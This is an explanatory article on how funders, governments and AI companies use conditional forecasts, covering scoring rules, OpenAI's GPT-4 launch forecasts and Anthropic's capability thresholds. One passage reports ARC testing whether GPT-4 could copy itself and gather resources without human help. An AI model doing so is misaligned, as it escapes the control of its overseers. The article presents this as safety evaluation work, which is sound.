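# How funders, governments and AI companies have used conditional forecasts on AI

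## What a conditional forecast offers a decision maker

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another occurs, such as the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack within a year if a company releases a certain model. The standard notation is P(outcome | condition), where the vertical bar means "given". A baseline forecast, P(outcome), is the probability of the same outcome without assuming the condition. Forecasters often give conditional forecasts in pairs, one assuming the condition holds and one assuming it does not, because decision makers usually want to know the difference between the two.

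Philanthropic funders, government bodies and AI companies have paid for or cited conditional forecasts while deciding which research to support, which rules to write and when to release a model. Many of the events they worry about have never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and numerical estimates based on informed judgement are one of the few kinds of evidence they can get. It is much harder to tell whether these forecasts have changed any decision.

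The case for conditional over baseline forecasts is simple. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US research organisation RAND, hold that decision makers have underused forecasts partly because a forecast seldom shows how a decision would affect the outcome. A 20% chance of some event tells an official little about whether a given course of action would shift the 20%. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. (By their own account language models did most of the drafting, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

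A conditional forecast can give a decision maker information that a baseline forecast leaves out. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast annual US economic growth in the five years to 2050. The median baseline forecast was 2.5%. Assuming a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, it was 3.5%, and the share of adults in the labour force fell from 62% today to 55%. The economists gave that scenario only a 14% chance on average, so it has little effect on the baseline, but a treasury official planning for it would still want the conditional forecasts. Separating the scenario's likelihood from its effects also helped to show that the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

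Baseline and conditional forecasts have to fit together. The baseline is an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely the condition is:

P(outcome) = P(outcome | condition) × P(condition) + P(outcome | no condition) × P(no condition)

*Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), from the forecasting website Metaculus, illustrates the idea with a forecast about Alphabet. Metaculus users put the chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and at 44% if it did not. If Bing had a 25% chance of reaching 5%, the baseline, or overall chance of the fall, would have to be 47%. Anyone who gave a baseline of 60% alongside those two conditional forecasts would be contradicting themselves. Karger and colleagues checked for this sort of inconsistency and went back to participants whose answers contained it.

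Conditional forecasts also avoid a problem with baseline forecasts, which can become wrong because someone acts on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose a large wave will come unless there is social distancing, and the government orders distancing whenever the forecast chance of a wave exceeds one half. Then no baseline forecast can be right, because a forecast above one half leads to distancing, which prevents the wave, while a lower forecast leads to no distancing, so the wave comes. The conditional forecast "a wave without distancing, none with it" is correct whatever the government does, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's choice.

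### Three ways of producing the numbers

**Prediction markets.** In a conditional market, people trade on an outcome, and the market cancels their trades unless the stated condition occurs. Using such markets to make decisions is called futarchy. The essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of Tesla's board considering whether to fire Elon Musk. Trades in one market on the share price count only if the board fires him, trades in a second count only if he stays, and the board compares the two prices. The economist Robin Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to get the same kind of estimate from ordinary contracts. One contract pays $1 if the United States moves troops, and another pays $1 if it moves troops and war follows. If the first trades at 40 cents and the second at 10, the market's estimate of the probability of war if troops move is 10/40, or 25%.

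Hanson made this proposal directly to Open Philanthropy, the funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. According to its notes of the conversation, he suggested that an aid organisation open a market on how far each candidate project would cut deaths, then fund the projects with the best predictions. Such markets now control real money, mostly in cryptocurrency. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, an October 2026 article from the digital-asset investment firm Galaxy, put the sum at $50.5m across 22 decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on cryptocurrency software and the votes of token holders.

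A conditional prediction market needs no separate scoring, because traders who were closer to the truth than the price make money and the others lose it. If the condition isn't met, everyone gets their stake back.

In an **averaged poll**, each forecaster states a probability and the organiser combines them. Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts as its consensus, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

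Each forecaster gets a score once the answer is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Both are "proper" scoring rules, meaning forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it does not, an average of +28. If the same person exaggerates to 90%, the scores become +85 and −232, and the average drops to +21.

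The third method is to recruit selected people and pay for their time. Karger and colleagues, working partly from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), did this on a large scale. FRI is a nonprofit that, according to its *About FRI* page, also uses conditional forecasts to identify promising policies on problems such as nuclear risk. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 professionals from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters (generalists with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60 for a survey that took eight hours on average.

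Superforecasters are scarce because a track record takes a long time to build. Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and colleagues (2024) note that identifying an elite group involves thousands of forecasters, hundreds of questions and several years. Domain experts, whom organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject, may have no such record. A panel also may not reward accuracy. The prizes in the Karger study went to the best written reasoning, and none of the payments it describes depended on being right, which is understandable because the questions run to 2030 and 2050. An organiser can apply the Brier or log score to a panel's forecasts later, if someone is still tracking the questions.

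Under all three methods, a forecast whose condition never occurs cannot be scored. Metaculus scores only the forecast in each pair whose condition occurred, and a conditional market returns the stakes if its condition is not met. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish forecasts that are correct about observable conditions from those that are correct about unobservable ones. A funder who makes a grant may eventually learn whether the with-grant forecast was good, but can never check the without-grant forecast, even though the decision required both.

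Scoring only one branch also tempts forecasters to steer the decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules, in general, fail to elicit correct forecasts once the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose the outcome has a 50% chance of happening if the funder makes a grant and a 5% chance if it does not. A forecaster who reports these probabilities expects a log score of about −0.69 with the grant and −0.20 without it. The forecaster therefore does better if the grant is not made, and can shade the with-grant forecast to discourage it.

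Randomised experiments avoid the problem because some people receive the treatment and others do not, so both branches occur. This makes it possible to test a newer source of forecasts, large language models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested them by giving them the plans that economists had registered before their experiments and asking for the size of the effect. It then compared the answers with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The models did substantially better than a guess of zero or the average effect in other papers, and their stated ranges held the true value about as often as they should. There is no such experiment for an AI law or a model release, so this success carries over to them only in part.

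### A grant, worked through

In a hypothetical example, a foundation uses four conditional forecasts to help decide whether to grant $10m to a group that promotes a safety standard for AI developers. Forecasters put the chance that developers adopt the standard at 18% without the grant and 30% with it. They put the yearly chance of an AI-caused harm costing $100bn at 1.0% if developers adopt the standard and 1.4% if they do not.

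Without the grant, the yearly chance of the harm is 0.18 × 1.0% + 0.82 × 1.4%, or 1.328%. With it, the chance is 0.30 × 1.0% + 0.70 × 1.4%, or 1.280%. The grant cuts the risk by 0.048 percentage points, and 0.048% of $100bn is $48m. A shorter route gives the same answer:

(0.30 − 0.18) × (0.014 − 0.010) × $100bn = $48m

So the foundation should pay, since it gets $48m of expected benefit for $10m. If the forecasters had expected the grant to raise adoption by only 2 points, from 18% to 20%, the benefit would be $8m and the foundation should refuse. The grant breaks even at a rise of 2.5 points. Someone who had only the baseline forecast of harm, 1.328% a year, could not tell these cases apart.

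The calculation assumes that the grant affects harm only through adoption, which could easily be false. If the grant drew engineers away from other safety work and so raised the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points whether or not developers adopted the standard, that would cost $50m and cancel the whole gain. The calculation also assumes that the standard causes the gap between 1.0% and 1.4%, but a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show cause and effect. Finally, it counts only one year of benefit, which understates the value of a standard that lasts longer.

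Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision makers who accept the same forecasts may still choose differently, because they have different aims, constraints and tolerance for risk. A foundation that cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about average returns might well fund the 2-point grant.

Similar reasoning can help a funder decide which events to watch. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people about which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and used their answers to write 75 questions. It ranked questions by "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of that risk. An event that would greatly change the estimate still scores low if the forecaster considers it nearly impossible. Among questions due for an answer by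 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Only eight forecasters rated the questions, so this figure is rough.

### Four grades of uptake

People can produce and trade many forecasts without any official using one. Astral Codex Ten's January 2026 *Mantic Monday* column described prediction markets whose monthly volume had grown from millions of dollars to billions. In one market, the chance of Iran's supreme leader losing power within weeks stood at 20%, but articles about the protests in Iran did not mention the forecast. "Uptake" here means use by someone with a decision to make, and it has four grades.

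| Grade | What happened | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | A decision maker paid for the forecast or asked for it | A contract, a grant record, or a funding note in the published study |
| Cited | A decision maker's own document or speech mentions the forecast | The passage itself |
| Consulted | The people taking a particular decision had the forecast beforehand and weighed it | Dated minutes, an internal memo, or an account from someone who took part |
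| Changed the decision | The decision would have been different without the forecast | A record of the earlier intention, a different decision afterwards, and something that ties the change to the forecast |

The Karger study's acknowledgements list a grant from Open Philanthropy, which is enough to call the study "commissioned". They also thank people who attended a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget and economic estimates for the US Congress. Evidently some people there heard about the work and commented on it, but nothing in the acknowledgements connects the seminar to a decision, so they are not enough to call the study "consulted".

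A forecast can meet one grade without meeting those below it. An agency may cite a forecast to support a choice it made months earlier, and a company may weigh a forecast in private and never mention it. Private use leaves little trace, so a grade based on public documents is a minimum.

The top grade is the hardest to earn because nobody can observe what the decision maker would have done without the forecast, just as nobody can score the half of a conditional pair whose condition was not met. The best available substitute is a commitment made in advance. Suppose the foundation in the example had written down that it would refuse the grant if the forecast rise in adoption was below 2.5 points, then received a forecast of 2 and refused. The link would be fairly clear. If it had instead planned to pay all along, received a forecast of 12 points and paid, the forecast might have been a useful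 check on its plans, but the record would support only "consulted".

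## OpenAI's forecasts before the release of GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 along with a system card, a document describing a model's risks and what its developer has done about them. Most of the *GPT-4 System Card* covers errors the model might make and ways people might misuse it, but one short section covers how the launch might affect the rest of the AI industry. OpenAI had recruited forecasters to compare different ways of launching GPT-4, so they were in effect making conditional forecasts about a decision the company was about to take.

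### Acceleration risk

OpenAI feared that launching GPT-4 would encourage AI companies to race each other. When one company releases a strong model, its rivals have a reason to hurry and may cut their testing short. OpenAI uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner, each of which it expects to make AI more dangerous for society. It cites *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 model of AI development by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as background.

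Nobody can forecast "bad norms" directly, so OpenAI asked about "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk, which it does not list. An indicator might be the date on which a rival releases a comparable model, or how long that rival spends on safety tests. The choice of indicator could easily change the answer. For example, a launch plan that delayed rivals' models but also led rivals to cut their safety tests would look good on the first indicator and bad on the second.

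A footnote to the same section quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which somebody would have to estimate. OpenAI published no comparable rule for the GPT-4 launch, so readers cannot tell how much acceleration would have persuaded it to wait.

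### The questions and the answers

OpenAI asked the forecasters how changes to the launch might affect the indicators, and lists timing, communication strategy and method of commercialisation as examples. This is a question about what a change would cause, not about what tends to happen when a company delays a model. Companies often delay a model because they have found a fault, so forecasters could treat a delay as evidence about the model itself. Two conditional forecasts can then differ because their conditions tend to occur in different circumstances, which is called the selection effect. OpenAI's wording at least discourages forecasters from including this effect.

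According to OpenAI, the forecasters predicted that "several things" would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4's release by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3, an earlier model. OpenAI does not report what the other "things" were or what the forecasters predicted about commercialisation.

In another footnote, OpenAI defines the "expert" forecasters' expertise by their numerical track record in competitive forecasting, and cites *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. So the forecasters were closer to superforecasters than to domain experts. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them knew the AI industry well or had tried GPT-4 before answering, though how hard rivals would work to match the model presumably depended on how good it was.

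The system card does not name the forecasters or give their number, the wording of the questions or the date of the exercise. The acknowledgements list 41 outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, but identify nobody as a forecaster. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), to which the system card is attached, credits four people with "acceleration forecasting": Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker. They are listed among OpenAI's own contributors, so they probably ran the exercise.

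The most serious omission is the probabilities. A delay would "reduce acceleration" whether it cut the chance of a harmful race from 60% to 59% or to 30%. The smaller cut would hardly justify six months without the product, but the larger one might. A reader who knows only the direction of the effect cannot do the calculation a funder would do before making a grant.

OpenAI was quite willing to publish numerical forecasts of another kind. Shortly after it began training GPT-4, its researchers predicted the model's final "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from the results of much smaller models. They used the formula

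L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training, a and b are constants fitted to the smaller models, and c is the error that would remain however much computing power they added. The prediction was very close. They also registered predictions, before training ended, of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems in a test set called HumanEval. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions held up well for five groups, and GPT-4 did worse than they expected on the easiest.

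Outsiders can check these forecasts, which have a method, a date and a result. OpenAI said it hoped that registering such predictions before large training runs would become a common goal, and AI companies have since tied some forecasts to their capability thresholds. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental", which may be why it published so little of it. Predicting a loss curve is also much easier than predicting what Google will do.

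### What OpenAI did

OpenAI gives acceleration risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launching GPT-4. An earlier version of the system card said eight months. The final version says six and explains in a footnote that some safety work, such as tests on earlier snapshots of the model, began before then. Training finished in August 2022, about seven months before the launch on 14 March 2023.

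The forecasters predicted the effect of OpenAI waiting six months longer than it already planned, so the six months it did wait do not count as a response to the forecast. Measured from the actual launch, a further six months would have meant a release in about September 2023. Some of the wait was spent on work that any commercial launch would have needed, such as training the model to follow instructions, and OpenAI does not say how much longer it waited because of acceleration.

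| Feature of the launch | Published forecast | What OpenAI did or said |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A further six months' delay would reduce acceleration | Reported no further delay, and gave no reason for deciding against one |
| Publicity | A quieter strategy than GPT-3's would reduce acceleration | Said that quiet publicity can have limited effect |
| Commercialisation | None | Offered GPT-4 to the public and to software developers, and kept its technical details secret |

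Someone could accept the forecast about timing and still decide to launch in March. OpenAI describes its approach as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from real use, and acceleration is only one part of reducing risk. A delay would also have postponed the good uses and the learning. These are respectable reasons to launch, but OpenAI does not apply them to the six-month delay.

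Extra time before the release could also have allowed more safety work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested early versions of GPT-4 to see whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. ARC did not have the final version, which was better in some relevant ways, and could not give the model additional training for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with that additional training, before anyone could reliably judge these abilities in the launched model. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without those tests and listed them as a next step.

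OpenAI did reply on publicity, saying it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet strategy may do little to limit acceleration when a product offers new abilities that are easy to use. It doesn't name the deployments, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fits the description. If the forecasters answered before ChatGPT's release, they lacked the most useful evidence on the question, and OpenAI had reason to discount their answer. Without a date for the forecasts, nobody outside the company can tell whether they answered before then.

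The GPT-4 technical report leaves out the model's size, design, training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI gives both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. Withholding these details may have slowed rivals by making the model harder to copy. It also protects OpenAI's lead, and OpenAI does not connect the decision with anything the forecasters predicted.

OpenAI separately analyzed how GPT-4 might affect international stability. It concluded that the most likely effect was higher demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed factors that could speed up a race, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, know-how passed between scientists and existing export-control agreements. This supports the worry behind the forecasts, although a company choosing a launch date cannot control most of those factors.

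### The launch as a signal to competitors

Seven months after GPT-4's release, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner 2023), which discusses OpenAI's conduct and how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. It recommends costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. Helen Toner wrote the paper in her role at CSET, but she was also on OpenAI's board at the time, so it isn't a wholly outside view.

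The paper treats the system card as a signal that OpenAI cared about safety. Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received it well, but it seems to have worked less well as a message to everyone else, because ChatGPT had become a sensation and overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview" of a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an older model already in wide use, and presumably saw no need for detailed safety tests of the kind it later published for GPT-4.

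This reading affects how far the forecasts can be relied on. By March 2023 ChatGPT had already shown rivals how many people wanted a chatbot, and delaying GPT-4 could not undo that. A delay might still have kept competitive pressure from rising further, which is a smaller benefit than preventing a race altogether. A forecaster would need to know which of these benefits the question was about.

Imbrie and colleagues present Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, as having signalled restraint more successfully than OpenAI did. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and did not release it for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive". Amodei has an interest in this account,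 and he gave it more than three years later. But if he is right, Anthropic did roughly what the GPT-4 forecasters thought would help, and within a year a competitor had launched a chatbot anyway. The episode shows how easily a rival's launch can cancel the benefit of waiting, though it doesn't refute the forecast, because OpenAI in 2023 was the leader that others were chasing.

### Why nobody can score the forecast of a delay

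OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March, so nobody can score the forecast that assumed a further delay. But if OpenAI released the questions and probabilities, anyone could now check the forecast for a March launch.

Checking that half would not settle the dispute about delay. Suppose one indicator was whether a rival would release a model as good as GPT-4 by March 2024. One forecaster, Ana, puts the chance at 70% if OpenAI launches in March 2023 and 40% if it waits until September. Another, Ben, says 70% in both cases. Only Ana's forecasts give a reason to wait. But OpenAI launched in March, so only the forecasts for a March launch can be scored, and those are the same. Ana and Ben each get a Brier score of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if a rival releases such a model and 0.7² = 0.49 if none does.

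OpenAI's remedy was to choose forecasters with good records, which is sensible but has limits. Forecasters build their records on questions whose answers become known, but no one can observe the effect of a delay that never took place. Someone who is very good at estimating whether an event will happen by a given date may be no better than average at estimating how much one company's choice would affect it. Other delayed releases might offer a rough comparison, but there are few, and each company had its own reasons to wait.

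It is also unclear whether the condition in the forecast about publicity was met. OpenAI does not say how quiet it intended the GPT-4 launch to be, or how to measure it against GPT-3's. If the condition had specified, say, a number of press briefings, a scorer would at least have known which half of the forecast to use.

### Grading the uptake

OpenAI recruited the forecasters and reported their predictions in the system card, so the case qualifies as both "commissioned" and "cited". "Consulted" probably applies too, but this is unproven. The card accompanied the launch, so people at OpenAI had the forecasts beforehand. The technical report credits Sandhini Agarwal as both co-lead of the system card and safety lead for the launch, so at least one person preparing the release had also helped lead work on the document containing the forecasts. The reply about quiet publicity also suggests that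 OpenAI had weighed the forecast against its own experience. There is no reply on timing, where following the forecast would have required the most from the company, and no sign that whoever set the date had read it.

There is no evidence that the forecasts changed OpenAI's decision. OpenAI did not delay the release by a further six months, the only option whose outcome is clear. The forecasts may have influenced less visible choices, such as the tone of the announcement or one of the options that OpenAI did not name. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish its launch plan from before the forecasters answered.

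## Forecasts behind AI companies' capability thresholds

When OpenAI asked forecasters about GPT-4, it had no published rule for acting on their answers. AI companies have since written policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and that describe those safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

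### What a company has to predict

A capability threshold is of little use to a company that notices it only after crossing it, because safeguards take time to build. This problem was pressing for Anthropic, whose early policies committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. To keep that commitment, it needed to estimate when the next level would arrive and how long the safeguards would take.

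Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, one of its reasons was that reaching a threshold had costly consequences, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. The same incentive presumably affects Anthropic's forecasts about itself.

The company also has to predict how much its safeguards would help. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is a comparison of two conditional forecasts:

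P(catastrophe | release with safeguards) should be little higher than P(catastrophe | no release)

Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly", and an argument in words is enough. The policy therefore creates a demand for judgements about safeguards without requiring anyone to state a probability or to ask an outsider for one. (FRI did ask outsiders for probabilities in a 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics.)

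The policy relies most openly on forecasting in its threshold for automated research and development (R&D). One way to meet that threshold is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate. Normal means both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI.
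- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration looks likely if the trend continues.

Anthropic measures progress in "effective" computing power, which combines larger computers with more efficient methods. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's output would not be enough to double the rate, since twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

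The word "expect" lets Anthropic treat the threshold as met based on a forecast alone. This makes sense because tests of finished models reflect research done months earlier, so a company that waited for the results could already be well past the threshold.

In principle, a forecast of this kind could also stop work. If Anthropic has built or will "imminently" build a model that crosses the R&D threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, the company promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Applying this rule requires forecasts of both Anthropic's progress and its rivals'.

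### METR's pilot on faster AI research

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a pilot study of what crossing such a threshold might lead to (METR 2025). It worked with FRI to survey 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI, and five had either research experience in machine learning or an advanced degree in a relevant subject. METR says these experts do not represent AI experts in general.

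The first set of questions asked how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold if AI systems reached certain results in research tests by 2027. The second set asked how likely extreme effects on society were if that acceleration happened. METR wanted to know how to interpret test results, which companies with threshold policies also need to know.

METR defined threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective computing power grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. This threshold is harder to meet than Anthropic's. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's threshold requires 81-fold growth in one year, while METR's requires an average of 729-fold (9 × 9 × 9) a year for two years. A forecaster could therefore give METR's event a 20% chance and Anthropic's a considerably higher one.

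| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration, baseline forecast | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration if AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society, baseline forecast | over 18% | below 0.5% |

Both groups thought that acceleration was most likely to come from improvements made after a model's main training, and that a sharp speed-up in the supply of computing power was unlikely.

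METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Such a question is called a crux, because its answer would bring two sides closer. The gap does shrink from 12 points to 2.5, but only if AI passes the test. The experts barely moved, so their forecast if AI fails must also be about 20%. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups gave AI a 25% chance of passing. Treating each median as one person's forecast, the formula for baselines gives the superforecasters' forecast if AI fails:

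(8% − 0.25 × 18%) / 0.75 ≈ 4.7%

The same calculation for the experts gives 19.8%, so a failed test would widen the gap between the two groups to about 15 points. Medians need not follow the formula exactly, and the 25% is an assumed figure, but the gap would widen whatever the likelihood of passing. The test is a crux mainly for the superforecasters, since its result would barely change the experts' forecast.

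Another test, RE-Bench, helped neither group because many participants already expected AI to exceed human scores on it by 2027. It is a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day. Assuming that a condition will be met adds almost no information for someone who is already nearly sure of it. One participant also suspected that developers would train models on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to, so a high score would show little about wider skill. A company that uses a saturated test as a warning will have the same problem.

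Under a third condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed more on the second layer, which covered extreme events such as a Covid-scale disaster or a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions, but the superforecasters started so much lower that the gap remained. The written reasons suggest that forecasters interpreted the condition differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were divided on this. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

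METR calls the results only suggestive. The survey had 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by a factor of a thousand or more, so one more participant might have changed a median noticeably. In its summary, the only decision METR links to the forecasts is its plan to investigate the source of the disagreement before running a larger survey. METR does not name an AI company that requested or used the forecasts. FRI has also described confidential work for AI companies, but outsiders can't examine the results.

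### Anthropic asks its own staff

Anthropic has used a quicker method, an internal survey. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the R&D threshold. As part of that assessment, it surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of "scaffolding iteration", meaning work on the software and tools around the model.

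The second answer is a conditional forecast of the probability that the model replaces a junior researcher, given three months of further tooling. Anthropic reported how many people gave even odds, so readers can infer that the median was below 50%, but not whether it was 5% or 45%. That difference matters a good deal if the aim is to rule out the capability.

Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Such discussions can clear up real misunderstandings, but they can also push answers towards what the company hopes to hear, particularly if it speaks only to those who gave the alarming answers.

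The question was also out of date. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Williams and Freund describe how it replaced this and a higher threshold with the single test of accelerated progress. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher cannot replace the whole research staff, but it might still double the pace of progress by making the existing staff much faster.

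In the card, Anthropic called this possibility unlikely by default. It argued that doubling would require either abilities broad enough to replace many senior researchers or extreme specialised abilities, which its staff would readily notice. The link between the survey and the threshold depends heavily on this argument.

The survey played a supporting role in the decision. Anthropic could no longer use its automated research tasks to rule anything out, because Mythos Preview beat the top human standard on all of them. The decision was based mainly on a qualitative judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, who drew on the company's daily experience of using the model. Anthropic described the survey results as consistent with that judgement, and admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for the judgement.

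METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey of this kind gave little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" in a survey of 18, where a single answer shifts the result by more than five percentage points. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

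A larger survey can still be poorly calibrated. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic considers this estimate somewhat too high, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains from AI.

The staff survey and the METR pilot both produced conditional forecasts, but they differ in most other ways.

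| | METR and FRI pilot | Anthropic staff survey |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters | 18 participants in an internal survey |
| What they knew | Public information, and the question's hypothetical test results | The model itself, and Anthropic's research work |
| Stake in the answer | None apparent | Their employer's product and policy |
| Condition | AI reaches set results by 2027 | Three more months of tooling |
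| Published result | Group medians | Number of people giving even odds |
| Use | Suggestive evidence on how to read tests | Supporting evidence in a threshold decision |

An outside panel could not easily have answered Anthropic's question, because the answer depended on long use of an unreleased model. Staff have that knowledge, but the published results include neither a record of their past forecasts nor a plan to check after three months whether the four were right. Anthropic could have provided both with little effort.

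### A threshold met by expectation

Over the next seven months the staff survey's question became less important, because Anthropic's progress sped up without any model coming close to replacing its researchers. On 22 September, Anthropic still reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI.

METR then published the results of a long investigation inside Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi quotes its central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. He adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt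 had expected only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up this year.

In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. If METR's estimate is about right, progress came close to doubling without the broad ability to replace senior staff that Anthropic had argued in April was necessary. The estimate does not settle the 2025 pilot's question, because it uses a different measure and a later baseline, and the pilot's deadline is 2029.

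METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement was small. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with a bot. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

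Anthropic's official position then changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card stating that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November it stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Zinner quotes the passage, as does thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

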